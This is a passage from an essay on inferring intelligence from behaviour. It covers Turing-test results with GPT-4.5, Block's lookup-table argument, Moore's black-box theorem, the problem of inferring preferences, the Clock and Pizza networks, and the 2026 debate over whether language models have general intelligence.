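A judge who picks the machine as the human in a three-party game also takes the person for the machine. Judges did this in 185 of 254 games when GPT-4.5 had its persona. Researchers call mistaking a hidden human for a machine the confederate effect, because the hidden humans are the organisers' confederates. In a well-known case from the first Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition held in 1991, three judges took Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a program. At least one of them did so because they thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

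A three-party game cannot show whether the judge found the person unconvincing or the machine especially convincing. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues separated the two by showing judges one response at a time, as they report in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the 2025 preprint of a study that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in October 2026. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges, on three language tasks and three image tasks. Half of the responses came from people. Human judges attributed 33% of people's picture captions to machines, 42% of their word associations, and 34% of their contributions to conversations. On each of these three tasks, they recognised slightly less than half of the machine responses.

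A verdict of "human" is weak evidence that the partner is a person. In the conversation task, judges said "human" for 66% of the people and 53% of the machines. If a partner is equally likely to be either, then by Bayes' rule that verdict raises the probability that the partner is a person from 50% to about 55%. Judges classed one chatbot, Blenderbot, as human 67% of the time when it was talking to another program, but classed people talking to each other as human only 64% of the time.

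These judges were reading conversations in which neither side was trying to expose the other. In an earlier version of the preprint, first posted in 2022, however, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues let judges put up to 20 questions to a person and to GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the judges identified the person every time. The difference may come from the questions, regardless of who asks them, since Rathi, Bergen and Jones found that people who only read transcripts of earlier interrogations performed similarly to the judges who had conducted them. But GPT-3.5-Turbo is also an old model, and its randomly generated personal profile may have been less effective than Jones and Bergen's persona.

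We would not conclude that a person who fails to convince a judge lacks intelligence, and we should be just as cautious about a machine that fails. The machine is also at a disadvantage, because it must deceive the judge while the person need only be honest. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model with no instructions would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it is an AI system. A judge who treated that failure as a lack of ability would be under-attributing intelligence to the model.

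### Machines as judges

If the imitation game depends on the judge's naive psychology, one can also ask whether a machine has a naive psychology of its own. Watt proposed an inverted test, in which the machine is the judge, to examine directly how it ascribes minds to others. The machine passes if it can tell people from machines in exactly the cases where human judges can. It should therefore fail to tell a person from a machine that passes the ordinary test.

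The cognitive scientist Robert French replied in 1996 that a very simple program with no intelligence could pass the inverted test. Its makers would ask many people questions that draw on half-conscious associations, such as how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, and store the pattern of their answers. The program would put the same questions to each candidate and accept as human those whose answers fitted the pattern. French also argued that the ordinary test could test for the same abilities as the inverted one, since an interrogator can, for instance, ask a machine to assess somebody else's replies.

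Recent results make French's program look realistic. Zhang and colleagues trained simple programs to classify responses, and these distinguished people from machines better than the human judges did. We have little reason to think such a classifier understands minds. Strictly, it would fail Watt's test because it is right too often, and passing requires a machine to make the same mistakes people do. But researchers can train a program on people's opinions instead, as Vafa and colleagues did with BERT.

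The AI judges also show that the responses contained clues that human judges missed. A machine can therefore pass as a person while differing from people in ways that other observers, perhaps including some humans, would detect. Zhang and colleagues gave the language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised AI responses more accurately than other judges. This supports the view that training can correct an observer's folk psychology. However, Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and how much participants said they knew about language models, so ordinary familiarity with chatbots may not be enough. If it isn't, Turing's preference for an average interrogator would exclude the people best able to recognise a machine.

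### What a pass measures

Jones and Bergen conclude that a pass shows how well a machine's behaviour fits the judge's model of people, or how badly it fits the judge's model of AI. This explains how GPT-4.5 could seem human more often than real people did. A person who is shy, brusque or unusually well informed may fit the judge's model of people worse than a program does. Judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, when guessing would have produced that error about half the time, so they did detect a difference between the program and real people but usually misjudged which was which.

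The effect of the persona is strong evidence that the judges were not measuring intelligence directly. The persona changed how GPT-4.5 behaved without retraining it, and judges chose it as the human 73% of the time, up from 36%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, which only rearranges what the user types and adds stock phrases. Zhang and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between how well AI systems imitated people and how well they did on conventional performance measures. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's press release about the *PNAS* study, Bergen says that models may be better at appearing human than at working out what that would take.

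A pass is still evidence of some ability. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot be enough, because each game compares the machine with a real person. Their argument is not conclusive, since judges who decide on style may prefer the machine's style. But a program that wins half its games must also give relevant replies to remarks nobody could foresee, for five or even fifteen minutes, and earlier programs had failed to do this for decades. The result is therefore good evidence that a language model can hold a short conversation about everyday matters, but weak evidence of skill at reasoning, which the judges seldom tested.

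These passes also do not meet Proudfoot's condition as it stands, because it requires the machine to appear intelligent, and Jones and Bergen asked their judges which partner was human. In 1950, asking which partner was human was closer to asking which seemed intelligent, because a machine's most obvious shortcoming was that it could not answer questions as an educated person could. A judge who now picks a partner as the human because it did not know something is not picking the one that seems more intelligent. To apply Proudfoot's condition, researchers would have to ask judges separately how intelligent each partner seemed.

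Outside the laboratory, people may treat the two questions as one. Watt reports that people attribute more cognitive ability to things they find more similar to themselves.

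## One behaviour, many possible mechanisms

A child who answers 56 when asked for seven eights may have remembered it, counted up in eights, or doubled 28. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour (the many-to-one problem), so the behaviour alone does not show which one is at work. A teacher is familiar with the alternatives for a child and can usually guess between them, but an unfamiliar agent may be using a mechanism that the observer has never thought of.

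### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known extreme case comes from Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, where he describes a machine that converses perfectly without working anything out. He aimed it at the behaviourist reading of Turing's test, and first made that reading as strong as he could. He replaced the tendency to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, because somebody who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid has the capacity without the tendency. He also let the behaviourist assume a definition of "sensible" that does not depend on a human judge. His argument can then be set out like this:

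1. According to the behaviourist, an agent is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it.
2. English has a limited number of words and people can type only so fast, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite.
3. A large enough team could therefore, in principle, list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
4. A machine that stored this list and took its replies from it would have the capacity to reply sensibly for an hour.
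5. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
6. The behaviourist's definition is therefore false.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its second line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three lines so far and types the fourth line of one of them. Block suggests that the programmers could keep the replies consistent by writing them all as one particular person would, such as his Aunt Bertha. He says the finished machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

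A behaviourist will reject the fifth premise, since the machine shows all the behaviour he requires for intelligence. Block defends the premise with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so they are really playing each other. His moves are brilliant, but anyone who learns how he chose them will stop thinking he is a genius. People therefore already accept that a performance can mislead them about the performer, depending on how he produced it. John Searle's Chinese room is a related argument about understanding, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read.

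Block accepts that mechanisms unlike ours can be intelligent. He imagines Martians who make films and write for our scientific journals, but whose psychological mechanisms are quite different from ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent. He concludes only that at least one kind of mechanism does not count as intelligent, however good the behaviour it produces.

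Parts of Block's idea are older. In the 1952 radio discussion with Turing, Max Newman remarked that in an hour or two somebody could write a program that found the best chess move by analysing every possible variation, if nobody minded waiting billions of years for the result. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy came closer to Block's machine in their 1956 preface to *Automata Studies*. They described a machine that looks up its response to every possible input in a "dictionary", and objected to Turing's definition of thinking because this machine would satisfy it without thinking in the usual sense.

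### How large the table would be

Suppose that a conversation contains 500 words, each from a vocabulary of 20,000. There are 20,000 possibilities for the first word, 20,000 for the second, and so on, which gives

20,000^500 ≈ 10^2150

strings of words. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, so Block counts sentences instead. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. This gives 10^1500 conversations.

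The programmers could save a lot of space by storing one reply to each remark instead of every sensible reply, so that the table branched only on the judge's sentences. With Block's figures, the judge's 50 sentences would still produce 10^750 branches. If every atom in the observable universe could hold one branch, the table could cover only the judge's first five sentences, which allow 10^75 combinations. Six sentences allow 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms.

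No such table could exist, then, and many people take this as a sufficient reply to Block. He answers that it does not matter. The behaviourist is proposing a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to hold in every possible case, so an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it. (He also suggests that the machine might fit into a universe where matter is infinitely divisible, but his argument does not depend on this.)

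An observer with a transcript, however, wants to know what actually produced the replies. Block's table cannot have produced them, because no such machine can exist. So although the table refutes the behaviourist's definition, it gives a judge little reason to doubt a good inference from a long conversation. Moor's inductive reading of the test requires only such an inference.

Smaller versions are more troubling. Block points out that people misread sentences, lose interest and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people would not need a perfect table. It might combine a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It would need replies only to what judges are likely to say, and Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in most of their games. Only testing could show how well such a hybrid would do, but the tricks alone are not enough, since ELIZA seldom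 fooled those judges.

Another objection is that the programmers must know in advance how long the test will last, so a tester could defeat the machine by choosing the length at random. Block replies that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. This fairly defends his counterexample, but choosing the length at random is still good advice for testers. By Block's figures, each extra sentence from the judge makes the table 10^15 times larger, while a person needs only another minute to answer it.

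### Whose intelligence the replies show

Some critics say that Block's machine does not show intelligent behaviour without intelligence, because the people who compiled its table were intelligent. Block agrees that the machine displays its programmers' intelligence. An observer who inferred that intelligence lay behind the replies would be right, and would be mistaken only if they attributed that intelligence to the machine.

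That mistake can still matter. Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought of. But the person at the other end of the radio hears each question before answering, and so can deal with one that nobody expected. The machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation started. If they overlooked a question, they can't step in to answer it, and an observer who expects the machine to handle it as they would have will be wrong.

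Block does not think the same is true of every program, even though people designed them all. If his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and typed it in. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could make a pun that had never occurred to its designers, and the credit would belong to the machine, just as a woman's ideas are her own even though her parents brought her up. A language model learns from human writing, but by this standard its replies show its own intelligence when it is working out something new rather than repeating what somebody wrote. One conversation may contain both kinds of reply.

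In a footnote, Block considers a table that nobody wrote, which arose by cosmic accident. He holds that it would be just as unintelligent, so the machine is disqualified because its processing is so elementary, rather than because people wrote its replies.

### What a machine of feasible size has to do

The artificial intelligence researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avoid the "exponential explosion of search", in which every extra step of a problem multiplies the work. Dennett used this idea against Block at a conference in 1978, proposing that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids the explosion. This definition would rule out Block's table.

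Block replies that Dennett's amendment supports him, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the agent. He also argues that "averts" is ambiguous. It could mean postponing the explosion long enough to get through the test, in which case some variant of the table might qualify. It could also mean avoiding the explosion altogether, but then people might not qualify, since our own mental processes may only postpone it.

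Dennett's point is more useful to an observer as evidence than as part of a definition, because a known limit on a machine's size lets the observer learn something about its mechanism from its behaviour. A terabyte of storage holds roughly 10^13 bits, so a machine of that size cannot contain a separate reply for each of the 10^75 ways a judge might fill his first five turns. If it would still reply sensibly to most of them, it must compress what it stores by generalising, using rules or patterns that produce many different replies from the same material and apply to conversations nobody entered in advance.

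The inference has two weak points. First, the judge sees only one of 10^75 possible conversations, so he must assume that the machine would have done as well if he had said something else. Second, a machine can generalise in many ways. ELIZA, which Block says takes about two hundred lines of code, has a reply to anything. If the user mentions his father, it may ask what else comes to mind when he thinks of his father. A better program might rely on patterns that work for the questions people usually ask and fail for others. So a machine too small to hold a complete table may still not generalise as a person does.

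### What a finite experiment can establish

*Automata Studies* also contained Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), which gives a mathematical result about what an experimenter can learn by testing a machine from outside. Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states. Each state has an output that the experimenter can see, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. The experimenter can choose inputs and watch outputs but cannot open the machine, so it is a "black box".

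Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, and that some further experiment would tell the two apart.

Suppose a box has one button and one lamp. An experimenter presses the button 100 times, and the lamp shows green every time. The box may always show green, or it may count the presses and show red from the 101st onwards. One more press would distinguish these two, but if the lamp is still green, the box could be one that shows red from the 102nd. However many times the lamp shows green, the results will also fit a box that shows red on the next press.

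If the experimenter knows that the box has at most 100 internal states, seeing green 100 times in a row is enough to show that it will always show green. To show red later, the box would need a different green state for each of the first 100 presses, because returning to an earlier state would make it repeat the same green states for ever. It would also need a red state, making at least 101. Moore proved a similar result for machines with several kinds of input, provided that the machine has no redundant states and the experimenter can always get it from any state to any other. Without the second condition, one irreversible step could make part of the machine's behaviour impossible to observe.

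An examiner's knowledge of human memory gives a rough upper limit on how many states a person can be in, but the limit is much too high for an exhaustive test. A memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than anyone could check. In practice, the examiner relies on a weaker assumption that an agent with limited storage is unlikely to contain a long list of special cases. To use this assumption, the examiner needs some evidence of how much the agent can store.

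Even a complete identification in Moore's sense covers only inputs and outputs. It lets the experimenter predict everything the machine will do, but no experiment of this kind can distinguish two machines that differ inside and always give the same outputs for the same inputs.

### One policy, three readings

An observer who could predict everything an agent would do might still not know how good the agent was at getting what it wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it. A planner, which includes any biases the agent has, turns those scores into choices. Together they produce the agent's policy, which is what it would do in every situation. They assume the observer already knows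 the whole policy, so watching for longer would not help.

Suppose a woman can have soup, salad or cake for lunch, and always has cake. At least three explanations fit her choice perfectly.

| Reading | Score for soup | Score for salad | Score for cake | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants cake | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest score |
| Anti-rational, wants to avoid cake | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest score |
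| No goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the scores |

Most people would also consider a fourth explanation, that she would prefer to eat healthily but has a weakness for sweet things. She might score salad at 1, soup at 0.8 and cake at 0.3, with a planner that chooses sweet food even when it scores lower. This explanation also has an opposite, in which the scores are made negative and the planner first reverses their signs.

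Watching what she does on a day without cake does not help us choose between the readings. If she has soup, we can fit the first reading by giving soup a score of 1 on such days, the second by giving it −1, and the third by adding soup to the list of things she takes regardless. We can adjust all three in the same way to fit any behaviour.

If intelligence is the ability to reach varied goals in varied circumstances, our judgement of the woman's intelligence depends on how we read her lunches. On the first reading, she gets the best available result every day. On the second she gets the worst, and on the third she has no goal to reach. Examiners in behavioural tests usually avoid this problem by assuming that the candidate wants to do well.

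Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, does not pick out the right one. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three readings in the table are barely longer. The first, for example, is the policy plus a few lines that give a score of 1 to whatever the woman does and have her choose the highest score. Reversing the signs in an explanation also takes hardly any extra code, so simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible account of what she wants from its opposite.

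The sensible account is probably longer than the three readings in the table, because it has to include the details of human weakness. For example, research on anchoring has found that an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's biases would have to include the size of that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer, but they don't prove it and label it a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language that made any explanation the shortest.

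Yet people constantly judge what others want and when they are being foolish, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. This comes close to proving one premise in the argument about behavioural tests, that the inference from behaviour needs an assumption about what produces the behaviour. It does not show where people get this assumption. Mill would have said they get it from their own case, which provides evidence that no amount of watching other people could.

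The inverse planning calculation of Baker and colleagues contains an assumption of this sort. In the maze with two gaps, the careful agent usually took the shorter route because β, the measure of its reliability, was positive. If β were −1.1 instead of 1.1, the agent would usually take the longer route, and going through the upper gap would be good evidence that it was heading for B. The path is consistent with a negative β, but an observer rules it out because he has never met a creature that carefully acts against its own goals and would not expect one to survive for long.

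### Two ways to add on a clock face

The examples so far are imaginary or deliberately artificial, but researchers have also found different mechanisms behind the same behaviour in real programs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to do modular addition. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting many internal settings until its outputs match a set of examples. Modular addition is how people add hours on a clock, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The clock in the study had 59 hours instead of 12.

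The networks learned to represent the numbers as points around circles. Some networks then added the angles, as the hand of a clock moves nine hours and then five more. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock.

Other networks used a method that few people would think of, taking the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, as do 2 and 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 3. The numbers 7 and 11 also add up to 6 on a clock, but their midpoint lies in the direction of 9, directly opposite 3. All pairs that add up to 6 have midpoints on the line through 3 and 9, and every other answer has its own line. A network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the face into slices, so the researchers call this method the Pizza.

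The Pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 12 and 6 is the centre, which lies on every line and so gives no answer. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs have a midpoint so close to the centre that the signal is faint. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers spaced differently, so pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

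Small changes in a network's design or starting settings could determine which method it learned, and some networks used both at once. Someone could ask two networks all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, find every answer correct, and still not know which method each network used. Zhong and colleagues told the methods apart by examining the networks' internal workings, including whether a network's signal for the correct answer became weaker when the two numbers were far apart.

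The networks learned the same task from the same examples but learned to do it in different ways, even though they were far more alike than a person and a computer program are. This also counts against assuming that a person and a machine will do a task in the same way because they learned it from the same examples.

### When a difference in mechanism matters

Someone who only wants to know what 9 and 5 make on a clock has no reason to care whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Other differences in mechanism matter a great deal. A program could multiply two-digit numbers by looking them up in a table of 8,100 products or by long multiplication. Both methods would get every two-digit question right, but the table has no entry for 123 times 45. By contrast, a child who multiplies in columns and a child who splits each number into tens and units will get the same answers for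 numbers of any length, unless one of them makes a mistake.

An observer needs to know whether the mechanisms that are still possible would produce different behaviour in the cases he is drawing conclusions about, but he doesn't need to know exactly which one is at work. For example, an examiner who expects a calculus student to manage a physics problem is assuming that she has a method that carries over to physics. He doesn't need to know which such method she has, but he does need to know whether she has memorised the answers instead.

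The two methods are equivalent if the claim is only that a network can add. The difference between them may matter if the claim is that the network will keep adding correctly when something disturbs its workings. For example, someone who planned to run Zhong and colleagues' networks on faulty hardware would have a reason to care whether they use the Pizza method, because random errors would probably do most damage where the signal is already faint.

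Block would say that some differences matter even if they never affect behaviour. By "intelligence" he means the possession of thought or reason. He extends his argument to a robot whose lookup table covers every possible sensory input, so that it acts as sensibly as a person in every situation, and he would still deny that it was intelligent. Such a robot would be intelligent on Legg and Hutter's broader definition. The disagreement is partly about what people mean by "intelligence", and no test result could resolve it.

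This disagreement has few consequences for actual tests, because every table anyone can build has gaps, and the gaps show up as failures in new cases. It becomes more serious with another of Block's examples, a machine that simulates a particular person by calculating the movements of all the particles in her body. The machine would need no table and would answer a question nobody had foreseen just as she would. Block thinks it would be computing trajectories, not doing philosophy, although he admits that he has not fully argued this. Even if he is right, an observer would be correct to expect the machine to answer the next question as well as she would.

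### When only the priors decide

By Bayes' rule, a test result can help an observer choose between two mechanisms only if it is more probable under one than under the other. If it is equally probable under both, it doesn't change the odds between them.

Suppose an exam consists of 20 questions from past papers. A candidate who has learned a general method has a 0.9 probability of getting them all right, and so does one who has memorised the past papers. An examiner may think a particular student is 50 times as likely to have learned the method as to have memorised the answers, because memorising so many would be very hard. For a program that may have had the papers in its training text, he might start with even odds. The student and the program both get full marks. The examiner should still be about 98% confident that the student has a method and only 50% confident that the program does,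 as he was before the exam. Another 200 questions from past papers would not change either figure.

One new question could change both sets of odds. If a candidate with the method has a 0.9 probability of answering it correctly, and one with only stored answers has a 0.1 probability, a correct answer multiplies the odds by 9. The program's odds rise from even to 9 to 1, or a 90% probability, and the student's rise from 50 to 1 to 450 to 1. A single question on which the two mechanisms would behave differently therefore gives more evidence about which one is present than any number of questions on which they would behave alike.

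Sometimes no question can distinguish between the possible mechanisms. Every reading in the table predicts with certainty each lunch that the woman eats, so her behaviour gives an observer no reason to favour one over another. Likewise, if two networks answer all 3,481 sums correctly, their answers can't show him whether each one uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Unless he can look inside the agent, he will end up with the same beliefs about the mechanism that he started with.

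This does not make the choice arbitrary, because priors can rest on other kinds of good evidence. Block's full table would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe, so its prior should be practically zero. Biologists know that an animal that reliably defeated its own purposes would be unlikely to survive, so that explanation should get a very low prior too. But if two observers start with odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 on a question that behaviour cannot settle, watching more behaviour will not change either observer's odds. Each may also feel repeatedly confirmed, because everything the agent does fits his explanation, without noticing that it fits the other one equally well.

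This seldom leads to disputes about other people, because most observers start from similar priors. They share no such priors about machines, and they disagree about whether it is fair to use different priors for a machine and a person who gave the same answers.

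## Whether machines should be judged by the standard we use for people

An examiner judges whether a student understands calculus only by what she says and writes. If that is enough evidence of her understanding, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine that says and writes the same things. On this view, an observer who starts with different priors for people and machines is prejudiced.

In 1950 Turing responded to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine could equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people. He said that people usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about this endlessly. He expected most of his opponents to accept his test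 rather than doubt that anybody else had thoughts.

But a convention can be sensible without being evidence. If people credited each other with thoughts only out of politeness, we could learn nothing about machines from that. The objection is incomplete without a reason to draw the same conclusion from the same behaviour in people and machines.

### When nobody can tell the difference

Harnad (2001) argues in *Minds, Machines and Turing* that if nobody can tell a machine from a person who has a mind, nobody has a non-arbitrary basis for saying that one has a mind and the other does not. Learning that the machine is man-made does not provide one, because nobody knows that being man-made rules out having a mind. Harnad asks readers to imagine discovering that nine friends they have known for forty years are all artificial. Some have nothing like a brain, while others match a human being down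 to the molecules. He thinks nobody could justify taking away the civil rights of any of the nine.

Harnad's conditions are much stricter than those of the usual Turing test. The machine must be able to correspond with many people for a lifetime, and in the version he considers decisive, it must also do everything that people do with their bodies. He makes an exception for a computer program that only exchanges messages, because the man in Searle's Chinese room could carry out such a program by hand without understanding the messages. He concludes that the program alone would not understand them either.

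Harnad also says there are always more ways to produce part of what people do, such as playing chess, than all of it. An exam or a five-minute conversation covers only a small part, so his argument gives little support for inferring intelligence from either. He is also mainly asking whether the machine has experiences, not whether it can reach varied goals in varied circumstances.

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, turns indistinguishability into a way of ranking any two agents. Agent B talks either to another copy of B or to agent A, which is pretending to be B, and guesses which it is. The two cases are equally likely. A counts as at least as intelligent as B if

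P(B guesses correctly) ≤ ½ + ε

where ε is a small allowance. This removes the human judge, but the result now depends on how good B is at guessing. If B is a brilliant chess program that always guesses by tossing a coin, then even a program that never replies counts as at least as intelligent as B. Human judges can also guess badly. Jones and Bergen's judges usually mistook GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human, so by Mitropolsky's rule it would rank at least level with people in general intelligence, which they had hardly tested.

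### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist used the same-standard argument to claim that current language models have general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*). (The linguist, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen of Jones and Bergen.) Their central step, quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, is that when people assess each other, they "do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding", but infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and Chen and colleagues say that the same applies to artificial systems.

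According to Johnson, who reported on the article for the University of California, Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that few people reach the third.

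People who argue that language models are intelligent answer many objections by comparing the models with humans. When critics object that the models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. They argue that a model doesn't need a body to be intelligent, since the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. To the objection that models need far more examples than a child does, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. This last answer is weaker than the others, because an agent that needs a great many examples may cope badly with a situation it has met only once, and coping with unforeseen situations is part of what Legg and Hutter mean by intelligence.

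Some of the replies concern Chen and colleagues' definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daniel Story points out at Daily Nous that this definition is itself centred on humans, yet Chen and colleagues reject the demand for a body as human-centred bias. In the same discussion, Kenny Easwaran doubts that systems can always be ranked by generality. He thinks some animals and some AI systems may have ranges of ability that differ from ours but are neither more nor less general. If he is right, "human-level" is a poor description of a language model, even a very capable one.

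Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that success on well-known tests does not establish general intelligence, which has historically meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Their demand for different evidence is fair, but their claims about what current systems cannot do are less secure, because such claims date quickly. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers on Leiter Reports, one contributor cited scores of 2% to 14% on a very hard exam, and another replied that the scores were already out of date.

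Another contributor to that discussion asks what "it" refers to when people say "it is intelligent". Test results can be added together only if they come from the same agent. A student's conversation on Monday and exam on Tuesday are both evidence about one person, but GPT-4.5's success in conversation is not evidence about a different model that does well in mathematics.

### Why a shared origin is evidence

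Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, replied to the central step at Daily Nous. He says that people do judge each other by behaviour, but they also know they are judging human beings, which is relevant. He compares this to recognising fruit in a grocery shop. A quick look is normally enough, but it wouldn't be if the shopper knew that many people had been making convincing imitations.

*Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (Sober, 2000) explains more exactly why origin matters. Sober asks how much a person can learn about others from her own case. Critics of Mill's argument from analogy say that one case is too small a sample, but Sober thinks they should ask whether the cases are related. Suppose there are two urns full of coloured balls. If their contents are related, we may learn something about the second urn from even one ball drawn from the first, but if they are unrelated, we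 learn nothing from a thousand.

Ancestry can provide the relation. Suppose two species behave in the same way because they inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. A single evolutionary change could have given both the same mechanism, while different mechanisms would have required at least two changes. The first hypothesis is simpler, and under some mild assumptions about inheritance Sober shows that

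P(self has M | other has M) > P(self has M | other has A)

M is the mechanism the observer knows from her own case, and A is another mechanism that would produce the same behaviour. If she and the other agent share ancestors, her having M is evidence that the other agent has it too. Other common causes, such as a shared teacher, can also provide this evidence, because students of the same teacher tend to resemble each other. This matters for calculus, which nobody inherits.

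Sober does not say how strong this evidence is, but invented numbers can show how it works. Suppose a woman solves a puzzle by working it out, and then sees another agent solve it. From the behaviour alone, she thinks it equally likely that the agent worked it out or used some other mechanism. She then considers how probable her own way of solving it would be under each hypothesis. Next, she sets the agent new puzzles. The probability of solving each one is 0.9 for an agent that works things out and 0.1 for an agent that does not, so each success multiplies by 9 the odds that the agent works things out.

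| The other agent | P(she works it out, if the agent does) | P(she works it out, if the agent does not) | Her confidence that the agent worked it out | After one new puzzle | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 99% | over 99% |
| An ape | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 97% | over 99% |
| An agent of unrelated origin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 90% | 99% |

The observer may be applying the same standard to all three agents, even though she draws different conclusions from the same behaviour. If she must always be 95% confident that an agent has worked out the puzzle before she gives it credit, the person meets her standard at once, the ape after one new puzzle and the unrelated agent after two. Chen and colleagues are right that people get credit on weaker behavioural evidence, but a single standard of confidence can produce this difference.

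A sceptic might ask how the woman can know that people's mechanisms resemble hers unless she already knows what goes on in other people. Sober accepts that she probably needs some tentative opinions about others to begin with, and asks only whether her own case should add anything to them. His argument does not justify every conclusion she might draw from her own case. If she walks down a street at lunchtime because she wants spicy food, she has little reason to think that everyone else there wants it too.

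### What the reply shows about machines

A different origin does not show that a machine lacks intelligence. The unrelated agent in the table starts at 50%, and good results raise that figure quickly. Sober thinks an observer who cannot extrapolate from her own case may still infer a mental state the way scientists infer other things they cannot see, by finding the hypothesis that best explains the behaviour.

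In *AI and the human mind*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, Vannacci (2026) argues that nobody has an explanation other than intelligence for people's cognitive behaviour. Engineers do know how language models work, he says, and statistical text prediction explains what the models do without assuming they are intelligent. In his view, showing that a system was intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

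This requires too much. Zhong and colleagues knew how they had trained their networks to add, but they still had to find out whether each one used the Clock or the Pizza method. Likewise, we can know how a model learns to predict text without knowing what it has learned to do in order to predict it. A complete account of the student's neurons would also explain everything she writes in her exam, but nobody would conclude that she did not understand calculus. Vannacci could reply that we get the concept of intelligence from people. But then people would count as intelligent whatever we learned about how they work, and his test would apply only to machines.

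Language models are somewhat related to us, because they learn from human writing and Sober counts learning among the common causes. But training adjusts a model to match the text by whatever mechanism works, which may not be ours. Shared text is therefore much better evidence that a model will give answers like ours than that it reaches them the way we do.

The argument would not count against intelligent aliens. Sober says that creatures that evolved separately share no ancestors with us, so our case is probably no guide to theirs, but we could still attribute mental states to them from their behaviour. Maudlin would more readily credit an alien than a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. A better reason is that a language model may give a good answer because a person once wrote it down, while an alien that had never come across human writing could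 not. An observer could therefore be more confident about the alien without being biased towards living things. The observer should be less confident if the alien had spent years studying our broadcasts.

Knowing an agent's origin can also suggest what to test. Brian Leiter, a philosopher and law professor, reports in the discussion on his blog that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to the models' training on written decisions, which leave out many of the reasons that move judges. An observer who knew how the models had learned could have predicted this weakness and chosen cases to test for it.

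### Judging a description by what it predicts

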